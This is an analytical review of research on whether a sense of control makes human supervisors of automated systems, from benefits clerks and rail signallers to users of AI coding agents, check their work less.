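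Participants who could change the forecasts picked the algorithm in about 73% of their choices, compared with 66% for those who could not. The reported p-value of 0.01 overstates the evidence for this small difference. It is about what one gets by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each person made four, and the difference came largely from people who picked the algorithm every time. The two groups also differed in how much their choice mattered, because participants who could change the forecasts knew that 40% of the time they would receive the source they had not chosen.

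The right to make changes raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, while people's confidence in their estimates rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. One would expect this pattern from an illusion of control. But people who had delegated everything had made no estimates of their own, so they may have understood the confidence question differently.

Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, by about 11 percentiles each time. They changed forecasts with large errors (26 percentiles or more) slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people do not work as an emergency brake.

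However, a forecast in this task is badly wrong mainly when a student does much better or worse than others with a similar background, and participants could not have identified those students by studying the nine facts more carefully. A clerk can check a proposed amount against the payslip, but these participants had no comparable record. Their changes show that a right to intervene can do harm when people lack the information to use it well, but not whether people with that right become careless.

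People's judgement also depends on when they see the system's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants and gave them support from a supposed AI system either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support influenced people's judgements, particularly when they saw it first. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their first experiment. When people saw the model's forecast before giving their own, their forecasts differed from it by about 8 percentiles on average, even though they could ignore it. When they forecast without seeing it, the difference was about 19 percentiles. A clerk who worked out the amount before looking at the system's figure would have something to compare it with, but no more power over the payment.

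### Being answerable for the result

Supervisors can be given more responsibility without more control. A clerk who has to sign for each payment can do no more about a wrong amount than before, but if the clerk misses it, some of the loss now falls on the clerk instead of the claimant. This should lead the clerk to check more.

Research on this idea grew out of experiments on how people behave when a machine shares the job of monitoring. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes one in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks. They tracked a target, reported their position at points on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Forty had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate.

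When the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without one missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and buttons, so they were equally able to respond. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overtrust probably doesn't explain these errors, because students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. The aid still raised total scores from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100.

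The same group of psychologists tried accountability as a remedy. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. The effect presumably depends on what people are accountable for, because a clerk who answers only for the number of claims completed each hour has a reason to check less.

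In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability improved the performance of professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave misleading information. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt more accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

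The second comparison is a correlation, so it has the same weakness as the invented office study. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without either causing the other. The researchers also made this comparison only after their planned one failed, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The planned comparison may have failed because professional pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so the experimenter's instructions added little.

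Nevertheless, the result is some evidence against the idea that a strong sense of personal influence produces neglect. Pilots who feel accountable for how they work with the automation probably also think their actions matter, and these pilots checked more. But people can feel accountable for outcomes they cannot change, as a clerk might for a payment that head office insists on making, so felt accountability cannot be used as a measure of perceived control.

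### Experience of failure

Making people accountable gives them more to lose from an error. Training can instead teach them that the system makes errors. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers identified the readings needed to test each diagnosis and logged which of these each person looked at.

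*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people relied more on unchecked diagnoses if the aid had never failed during their training. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in a related one. Most of those who accepted it had not checked everything they needed to.

Trainees who see the aid fail learn that errors are more common than they thought, but they don't gain any new power over it. Their behavior is therefore experimental evidence that people review more when they have reason to expect errors, and this evidence doesn't depend on comparing trusting people with distrustful ones. Manzey and colleagues also found, in their second experiment, that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a record of reliable work did. The effect may be brief, since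 programmers in the coding study seemed to lose their alertness after a single success.

Designers can also build in checks meant to keep users' attention on the system. Cotter (2023), in *Trust in automation and the consequences of reliance on monitoring checks*, tested such checks on people working with systems of differing reliability and got mixed results.

### Changing how much the system does

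When employers automate more of a job, they usually leave the supervisor the final decision but take away most of the work that leads up to it. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of this in their first experiment. After several hours of training, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Fourteen diagnosed and repaired its faults without help. Another 14 had an aid that named the fault, 14 had one that also listed the repair steps, and 14 had one that carried out all the steps once the student confirmed them.

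Each reading on the display stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Students needed two to four readings to test most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, they also had to operate the system themselves to rule out an alternative. They knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the researchers had warned them to check it.

Students generally followed this advice. They opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this share did not decline during the two hours they worked with the aid. They stopped looking at readings that were relevant but not necessary, a sensible way to save effort. The three groups differed only on the most complex faults, where students whose aid did everything completed fewer of the checks. These students usually opened the readings but skipped the extra step of operating the system.

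The students with the most automated aid also decided faster, in about 21 seconds instead of 28. They didn't necessarily check less, because the measured time included sending the repair order, which the other students had to enter themselves.

Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it, while only one of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. Of those 18, six had an aid that only named the fault, seven had one that also listed steps, and five had one that did everything. We can conclude little from this small difference, because with 14 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by six or seven people for the difference to be statistically significant.

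Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so their clicks alone would have made them look careful. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

None of this suggests that people check less because they have more control. If anything, the students who did the least of the work also checked slightly less. If their sense of agency fell with each step that the aid took over, as it did in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, then the students with the weakest sense of agency checked complex faults least. But this is a guess, because Manzey and colleagues asked students about their workload, not how much control they felt.

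The students with the most automated aid may also have lost some actual control. When everyone went back to working without an aid, the other two groups kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had at the start, while students who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. This is a small laboratory example of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. It is unclear whether the students knew that they had fallen behind.

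Earlier experiments on the division of work had mixed results. In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of aircraft icing, which Manzey and colleagues review, pilots performed worse with inaccurate aids than with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the kind of icing. Many pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

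In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them in time. Operators with the veto spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses. The veto gives operators less control, because the aid no longer waits for them to act, but it may make them more watchful. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups were under different time pressure and that practice had strong effects, so the veto may not have been the cause.

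### Does more control cause less review?

Dietvorst and colleagues showed convincingly that a little control makes people more willing to accept a machine's judgement, and Sele and Chugunova found a smaller effect in the same direction. Neither experiment shows that control makes people check less, because neither recorded checking. The experiments with the life-support system did record it, but the researchers varied people's experience of failure or their share of the work, not their control over the aid. None of these experiments combined measures of how much control people were given, how much they felt they had, and how much they checked.

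Recent studies of AI agents have come close to testing the effects of control. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what programmers tested, but gave them all the same power to edit the code. Tang and colleagues gave everyone who watched an agent work the same power to pause or skip. Researchers could adapt either study to test control by randomly assigning which participants could edit the agent's work and which could only approve or stop it.

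They should not expect every kind of control to have the same effect. The earlier model of when review pays assumed that a clerk who finds an error can always correct it. If k is the chance that the clerk can, the condition becomes

p × d × k × L × (1 − r) > c

With the earlier figures (2% of claims wrong, a full check that catches half of the errors, a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5), the clerk's reason to check depends greatly on what the clerk has the power to do.

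| What the clerk can do | k | r | Expected saving per check | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors to head office, which corrects four in ten | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Change the amount before payment | 1 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Change the amount, with four in five wrong payments recovered later | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | No |

Each row gives the clerk more control than the one before. The power to change amounts makes checking worthwhile, but the power to recover payments makes it wasteful again. A clerk who stops checking because payments really are recoverable is not complacent, but one who stops because they wrongly believe this may be. An experimenter can study the mistaken clerk only by changing what the clerk believes while leaving their actual power the same.

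One way to do this is to give people controls that don't work, as in the experiments with social media sliders. An office could run a trial on practice claims in which half of the clerks, chosen at random, have a "recall payment" button that does nothing. The researchers would ask all the clerks how many wrong payments they expected to recover, and log the files they opened. If clerks with the button expected to recover more and opened fewer files, that would be direct evidence that an illusion of control reduces review. If they expected to recover more but opened just as many files, that would cast doubt on that effect.

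## Surveys, observation and accident reports from work

Researchers study what supervisors do on an ordinary working day by surveying them, watching them, reading the logs their software keeps, or investigating after something has gone wrong. This work has real consequences, unlike a trial in which clerks process practice claims and nobody's rent depends on the result. People who answer a survey can describe their beliefs but may misjudge how much they check. Logs record what people did but not why, and an accident report describes a day on which the checking failed. None of these studies assigned people more or less control at random, so where a belief is linked to checking, either could have caused the other.

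### Rail signallers

On parts of the British railway, a system called Automated Route Setting reads the timetable, sets each train's route and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it to make sure each train gets the right route at the right time. They can switch the system off, block it from one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

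Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system, at four signalling centres. During 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, a researcher recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS".

The respondents' overall trust was neutral, and three of them strongly disagreed that they trusted the system. They all agreed that it worked well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves. None of the statements was about how much influence they had over the trains, so the results do not measure perceived control.

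In Lee and Moray's model, people work by hand when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the automation. Yet only one signaller chose not to use the automated route-setting system while the researcher was there. The model doesn't account for the work of setting every route by hand. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a signaller can overrule one decision and leave the rest to the system. During disruption, signallers have the most work but get the least help from the system, because that is when they trust it least.

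#### What the signallers did

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Not signalling ("quiet time") | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers worked very differently even at the same workstation and time of day, when they handled almost the same trains. To see whether trust explained this, Balfe and colleagues sorted the signallers at each workstation into high, medium and low groups for each activity. Those who intervened least had more trust in the system and felt they understood it better. The researchers found no such difference between those who monitored most and least.

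Signallers who trusted the system more therefore overruled it less often, but they did not watch it detectably less. The results for quiet time are closer to the usual picture of complacency. Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to believe that the system was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions, but nobody left the workstation for longer than 2 minutes 55 seconds.

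The signallers who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its planned actions, although the researchers say it does not announce its routes. These signallers may have overestimated how much warning they would get of a bad decision, which would be a kind of illusion of control. But they may only have disagreed with this statement less strongly than the others did, or had some other information in mind.

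The comparison of monitoring had little chance of detecting a difference because it compared only eight signallers with six. Their average ratings had to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. The results for intervention are somewhat stronger, since seven of the 19 statements showed a significant difference and chance alone would produce about one. However, people who like a system tend to rate it well on everything, so the seven results aren't independent.

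A single session is also only a rough guide to how someone normally works. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although he was at the same workstation and it ran smoothly both times. Signallers may have been more attentive than usual because a researcher was recording their behaviour.

The researcher also could not observe attention directly, so she recorded monitoring as active when the signaller sat up and passive when he sat back. Passive monitoring made up slightly more than half of the monitoring time. Signallers often intervened straight after a period of passive monitoring, so they must have been taking in at least some of what was on the screens. Balfe and colleagues suggest that experienced operators relax in this way to save effort when they don't expect to have to make a decision.

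### Knowledge workers who use generative AI

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The participants described 936 tasks, about three each, and reported whether they had thought critically during each one.

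Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The analysis adjusted for characteristics of the task and of the person, such as occupation and a general tendency to reflect on one's work.

Both results fit the earlier model of when review is worthwhile, because confidence in the AI makes checking seem less useful, while self-confidence makes it seem more useful. The second result also agrees with Prinzel's finding among student pilots. Self-confidence differs from perceived control, however, because someone can be confident of writing a good report without believing that they could correct whatever the AI did to it. If the two were the same, the survey would count against the idea that feeling in control makes people careless.

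Expertise could produce the same pattern even if confidence had no effect. An accountant who asks an AI to summarise a set of accounts knows which figures to compare, while a colleague in marketing may not. Workers in the survey named unfamiliar subjects as an obstacle because they found it hard to improve the AI's answers on them. They also mentioned time pressure and work that they did not consider part of their job.

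The workers counted setting a clear goal, refining a prompt and checking the answer against other sources as critical thinking. Someone who reported less critical thinking might therefore have spent less time on the prompt but just as much time checking the result.

#### What people can report about their checking

Because people find it hard to observe their own thinking, Lee and colleagues asked about actions that would indicate it. They began with examples, such as checking that a piece of code was accurate. The examples made the questions clearer, but they may also have shown participants what a conscientious worker was supposed to say.

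A more basic difficulty is that people can honestly report checking that does little good. The clerk who only glances at each claim would do so. In the survey, lack of awareness was one of the barriers to critical thinking, and a worker who never thought of checking may not remember that the task needed checking.

Asking about particular tasks reduces this problem a little. In the laboratory study of coding agents, ratings of thoroughness were informative only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, whereas the survey's data on 936 tasks mix comparisons within and between people.

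It is also unclear how much of the reduction in critical thinking was a mistake. People may be confident in an AI because the task is easy, such as shortening a routine email, and then they have little reason to think hard about the answer. The survey did not record whether the AI's answers were right, so it could link confidence with less effort but could not identify overtrust.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

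Logs record what people did, regardless of what they remember. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can approve each step or turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent in either case.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

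The researchers at Anthropic think that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the same figures to mean that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Experienced users interrupted almost twice as often as new users, but still in only 9% of turns, compared with 5%.

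#### A change of method or a fall in review

A supervisor who stops approving steps may be checking in a different way or checking less. Each of these changes would leave different evidence, as would a move to harder work.

| As users gain experience, they... | Approval of each step | Interruptions | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to intervening when needed | Falls | Rise | About the same, or fewer |
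| Check less | Falls | Stay level or fall | More |
| Take on harder tasks | No clear change | Rise | Probably more |

Anthropic's figures fit a change in how users check better than a simple drop in checking. But users would also approve less and interrupt more if they checked less and took on harder tasks. The researchers mention harder tasks as a possible reason for the increase in interruptions. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how many errors users missed, which the figures do not include.

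Interruptions may increase partly because experienced users rely more on auto-approval. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they seldom need to interrupt it. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve steps and at another when they use auto-approval, and that experience changes only how often they use each. For the total to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, the rates would have to be 1% with step-by-step approval and 21% with auto-approval. That gap is very large, so experience probably also changes how often people interrupt within each mode. The calculation assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns.

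The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 by publication in February must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing than others to use auto-approval from the start. If so, the figures overstate how much any one person changes.

Not all interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing information or correcting the agent in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude, the company's AI model, sorted the interruptions into these categories. We can learn very little from a turn without an interruption, because the user may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

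#### How much approving each step achieves

Step-by-step approval is only worth keeping if people look at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of approval requests, and many eventually stop paying close attention to them. Most of the steps may deserve approval, so the 93% doesn't prove inattention. But it suggests that a typical user who turned on auto-approval would give up the chance to refuse about seven steps in a hundred. A user who spent the saved time reading the finished code might review the work better than before.

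Checking a step beforehand is less worthwhile if a mistake can be undone. Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But an AI model judged this from limited context, and even a reversible action will not be reversed if nobody notices that it needs to be.

Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop looks like a sensible response to a better agent, but Anthropic holds the data, so outsiders cannot check whether its employees also let more errors through. The company also makes the agent and chose the measures.

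#### Experts who delegate more

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that delegating more is not a sign of carelessness, since experts delegated more than novices and succeeded more often. The study covers about 400,000 sessions, and an AI model read the transcripts to rate how well each user knew the subject. A novice's instruction led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about twelve for an expert's. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, for example through passed tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate or greater expertise.

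The experts' longer runs therefore don't look like simple neglect. However, the model's expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. People who supervised well were more likely to be rated as experts, so the link between expertise and success partly results from how expertise was measured.

Users also leave most of the detail to the agent. On average, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who decides what to build may rightly feel in charge of the plan, but that feeling would be misleading if it extended to thousands of words of output they hadn't read. The study did not measure how much control users felt.

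In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic about experienced users. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time but miss silent faults. They also argue that people who rely on AI agents gradually lose the skills they need to oversee them, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

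Their paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own. It does suggest a gap in the company's logs. A developer who trusts the plan and the tests will see little reason to interrupt, so a low interruption rate could reflect confidence in checks that are too weak, even if the developer is watching throughout.

### Overrides in clinics and benefits offices

Hospitals have used automated advice for decades, including programs that warn a doctor when two drugs may interact. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, that clinicians override many of these warnings. The review attributes this to frequent warnings of low relevance, which tire clinicians and reduce their trust.

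A doctor who overrides a warning carries on as before, which may take only a click, while overriding a proposed amount in a benefits office means changing it, which usually takes some review. A high override rate could therefore be a sign of inattention in the hospital but of independent judgement in the benefits office.

Even in the hospital, researchers can learn little from the override rate alone. Suppose a program gives 1,000 warnings and 50 of them matter. A doctor who reads every warning and judges them all correctly will override 950. A doctor who reads none and acts on 50 at random will also override 950, but will on average act on only two or three of the warnings that matter. Researchers have to judge the individual cases to tell these doctors apart.

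Clinicians can also trust a system too much. Wong and colleagues note that radiologists who rely heavily on computer aids may read images less well. They also cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm, in part because its operators relied on it too heavily. The review gives no rates for distrust or overtrust in medicine.

Overrides by caseworkers are just as hard to interpret without a record of which decisions were right. Appeals provide only a partial record, because people who are paid too little are much more likely to complain than people who are paid too much. An office that judged its caseworkers by successful appeals would learn about underpayments but miss most overpayments. It could instead recalculate a random sample of approved claims to see which errors each caseworker had let through.

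### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division was on its second lap of a set route in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. It was going about 45 miles an hour as it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed it to use emergency braking to make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene.

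The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

A rough calculation shows how much control an attentive operator would have had. At a speed v of 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour), with a reaction time t of 1.5 seconds and hard braking a of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

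v × t + v² / (2a) = 30 + 29 = 59 metres

The car covered that distance in about three seconds, so an operator who saw the pedestrian at least that long before the impact could have stopped in time, if these assumed figures are about right. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake throughout, but she had almost no actual control while she was looking down, because she could not notice the danger.

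#### What the employer did

The company trained its operators and filmed them with a camera in the car, but filming keeps operators attentive only if someone reviews the recordings and acts on them. The company had also switched to a single operator in each car, so no colleague was on board to notice that this operator was looking away. And it had deactivated the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

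The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed the company's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It listed other contributing factors, including the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

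The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is a reasonable interpretation, but people also look at their phones while driving manually. To know whether the automation made distraction more likely, one would have to compare how often the same operators looked away with and without it.

The crash is even weaker evidence about perceived control. The operator may have thought the car would cope, which would be overtrust. She may have thought occasional glances at the road were enough, which would be an illusion of control, or she may not have thought about it at all. The investigators ruled out fatigue, impairment by drugs or alcohol, and a lack of experience or knowledge of the system, but all three possibilities remain open.

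#### Why accidents can't show how common complacency is

Investigators study trips that end in a crash, but have no comparable record of trips on which a supervisor looked at a phone and nothing happened. If they find that supervisors were inattentive in about half of all accidents, that figure could come from a workplace where inattention is rare or from one where it is common.

| Share of working time when supervisors are inattentive | How much more likely an accident is at such times | Share of accidents with an inattentive supervisor |
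|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 50% |
| 5% | 20 times | 51% |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 52% |

Inattention is rare but extremely dangerous in one of these invented workplaces, and common but only moderately dangerous in another. An employer would need different remedies for each, but their accident reports look the same. Observing people during normal operation, as with the signallers, provides the missing figure in the left-hand column.

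Hindsight also distorts how accident reports judge supervisors. When signallers turned to something else at their desks, they did so for an average of 20 seconds at a time. If the system had sent a train the wrong way during one of those breaks, an investigator would have found that the signaller was chatting at the time, though the same break would have seemed unremarkable on any other day. After an accident, everyone knows where the supervisor should have been looking and when, so almost any amount of checking that missed the fault looks like too little.

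Judging supervisors by a standard that existed before the accident guards against hindsight bias. The Tempe operator's behaviour looks poor by such a standard, because her job was to watch the road and her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She would have been just as complacent if the road had been empty. Other cases are harder to judge, especially those in which a supervisor looked at the right display a few seconds too early to see the problem.

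### Perceived control and recorded checking

None of these workplace studies measured both perceived control and recorded review in the same people. Balfe and colleagues came closest. They observed signallers and asked whether they could understand and predict the system, but someone who can predict a bad decision may still be unable to prevent it. Lee and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, while Anthropic's figures cover behaviour but not beliefs. Mosier and colleagues compared how accountable professional pilots felt with how they checked the system, but did so in a simulator. Other studies may well have combined the two measures, for instance among clinicians or caseworkers.

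A company that already logs how people supervise its software could also measure how much control they think they have, at little extra cost. Before a random sample of sessions, it could ask users how many of the agent's next ten mistakes they expected to catch, and how many of the ones they missed they could fix later. It could then compare the answers with what each user opened, tested and interrupted. An independent check of the finished work would show how many mistakes got through, and so which users had overestimated their control.

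## How far laboratory findings carry over to workplaces

Workplace studies rarely record both what supervisors believe and what they check, so an employer who wants to know whether feeling in control makes staff careless has to rely largely on experiments. These can mislead, because an effect found in the laboratory may be reversed at work, or be much larger or smaller. A questionnaire that distinguishes careful students from careless ones may also fail to do so among staff.

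Laboratories and workplaces differ in at least eight ways that could affect how much people check. The last column of the table gives the expected effect of each difference, based on the earlier model of when review is worthwhile.

| Feature | Typical experiment | Typical workplace | Expected effect on review at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of errors | One every few minutes | One in weeks or months | Lower |
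| Length of experience | An hour or two | Years | Lower, if the system has been reliable |
| Expertise | Students with brief training | Trained staff | Better checks, perhaps fewer of them |
| Stakes | Points or a small bonus | Money, health or lives | Higher |
| Workload | Fixed by the researcher | Uneven, with busy spells | Lower in busy spells |
| Accountability | Brief, to a researcher | Lasting, to managers or courts | Higher, if people answer for accuracy |
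| Colleagues | None | Others who check before or after | Higher or lower |
| Power to stop the system | Free and immediate | Often limited or costly | Lower |

### One error in fifty working days

Suppose a benefits system makes one error in 5,000 decisions and a clerk handles 100 decisions a day. The clerk encounters an error every 50 working days on average, or about five a year. If the clerk catches half of them, the average time between catches is 100 working days. The chance that any 50-day period contains no errors is 37%. If a software update made errors four times as frequent, the clerk would still take 25 working days, on average, to catch the first one.

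Some of the resulting fall in checking is sensible. A full check cost 5 and caught half of the errors. When the system got 2% of claims wrong, checking was worthwhile if a wrong payment cost more than 500. With one error in 5,000 claims, a wrong payment would have to cost more than 50,000 for checking to be worthwhile. Experiments with frequent faults therefore study people who have unusually good reasons to check.

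A suspicious sign is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose an odd date on the payslip accompanies 80% of wrong amounts and 5% of right ones. If half of all claims were wrong, an odd date would point to a real error 94% of the time. If only one claim in 5,000 is wrong, a clerk sees about five odd dates a day, and more than 300 are harmless for each one that points to a real error, so few people would keep opening the file to check.

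### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have found that people miss more targets in a visual search when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. People then demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up the search sooner. *Why we don't see lions, bombs and breast cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did.

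Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

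| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

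Greater reluctance to report cancer probably explains only part of the difference. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, radiologists whose false alarms fell from 27% to 20% should miss about 17% of cancers, well below the observed 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with only 50 cancers, some of the gap could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But they point out that radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and that nobody could read the thousands of normal images needed to make cancer rare in a laboratory. They argue that motivation was probably higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. If so, the higher stakes in the clinic did not make up for the rarity of cancer there.

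The clerk's errors are fifty times rarer than the cancers in that clinic, so we can't estimate from either experiment how many the clerk would miss. Comparing two dates is also easier than finding a faint shadow. But the clerk could still make both of the mistakes that searchers make, assuming that an odd date has an innocent explanation and closing the file too soon, without any change in how much control the clerk feels.

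Rare errors could, however, sustain an illusion of control, because clerks get little evidence of how many they catch. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, suggested in AuntMinnie's *Cancer's rarity may lead to mammography misses* that radiologists could start the day with a few minutes of practice images, half of them showing cancer, and learn immediately whether they were right. Evans and colleagues also suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases to audit their readers. If a benefits office did the same, clerks would see errors more often and learn which ones they miss.

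### Better performance in the clinic

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues found that nine experienced radiologists performed better, on average, in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). In the laboratory, the radiologists rated mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared these ratings with the original decisions about which women to recall for further tests.

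One possible reason for the disagreement with Evans and colleagues is how researchers find their cases. If they know about many of the cancers only because someone noticed them in the clinic, this selection will make the clinical readings look good. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by giving old cases to new readers.

How well findings carry over also depends on the test materials. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between test sets and real clinical reporting for radiologists as a group, provided the readers could compare a woman's images with her earlier ones. The test location may matter less. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists read test sets either at workshops or at their own clinics, with no significant overall difference in performance. However, both groups were reading test sets, so the comparison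 is only weak evidence of how people perform in ordinary work.

The radiologists in Gur's study also differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory. If the same is true of supervisors, a personality scale may have less variation to predict at work than in an experiment. Workplace routines could reduce the differences by making careful and careless people follow the same steps.

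These radiologists searched the images themselves and did not supervise an automated system in the sense used here. The studies are therefore evidence about detection and differences between settings, but not about overtrust.

### Professional recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment with recruiters comes closer to the clerk's job. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so the correct choices were known.

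Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI and knew whether it was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they assessed 32 without feedback. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes about five errors in 32 applications, so recruiters using it saw as many errors in under an hour as the clerk sees in a year.

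The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
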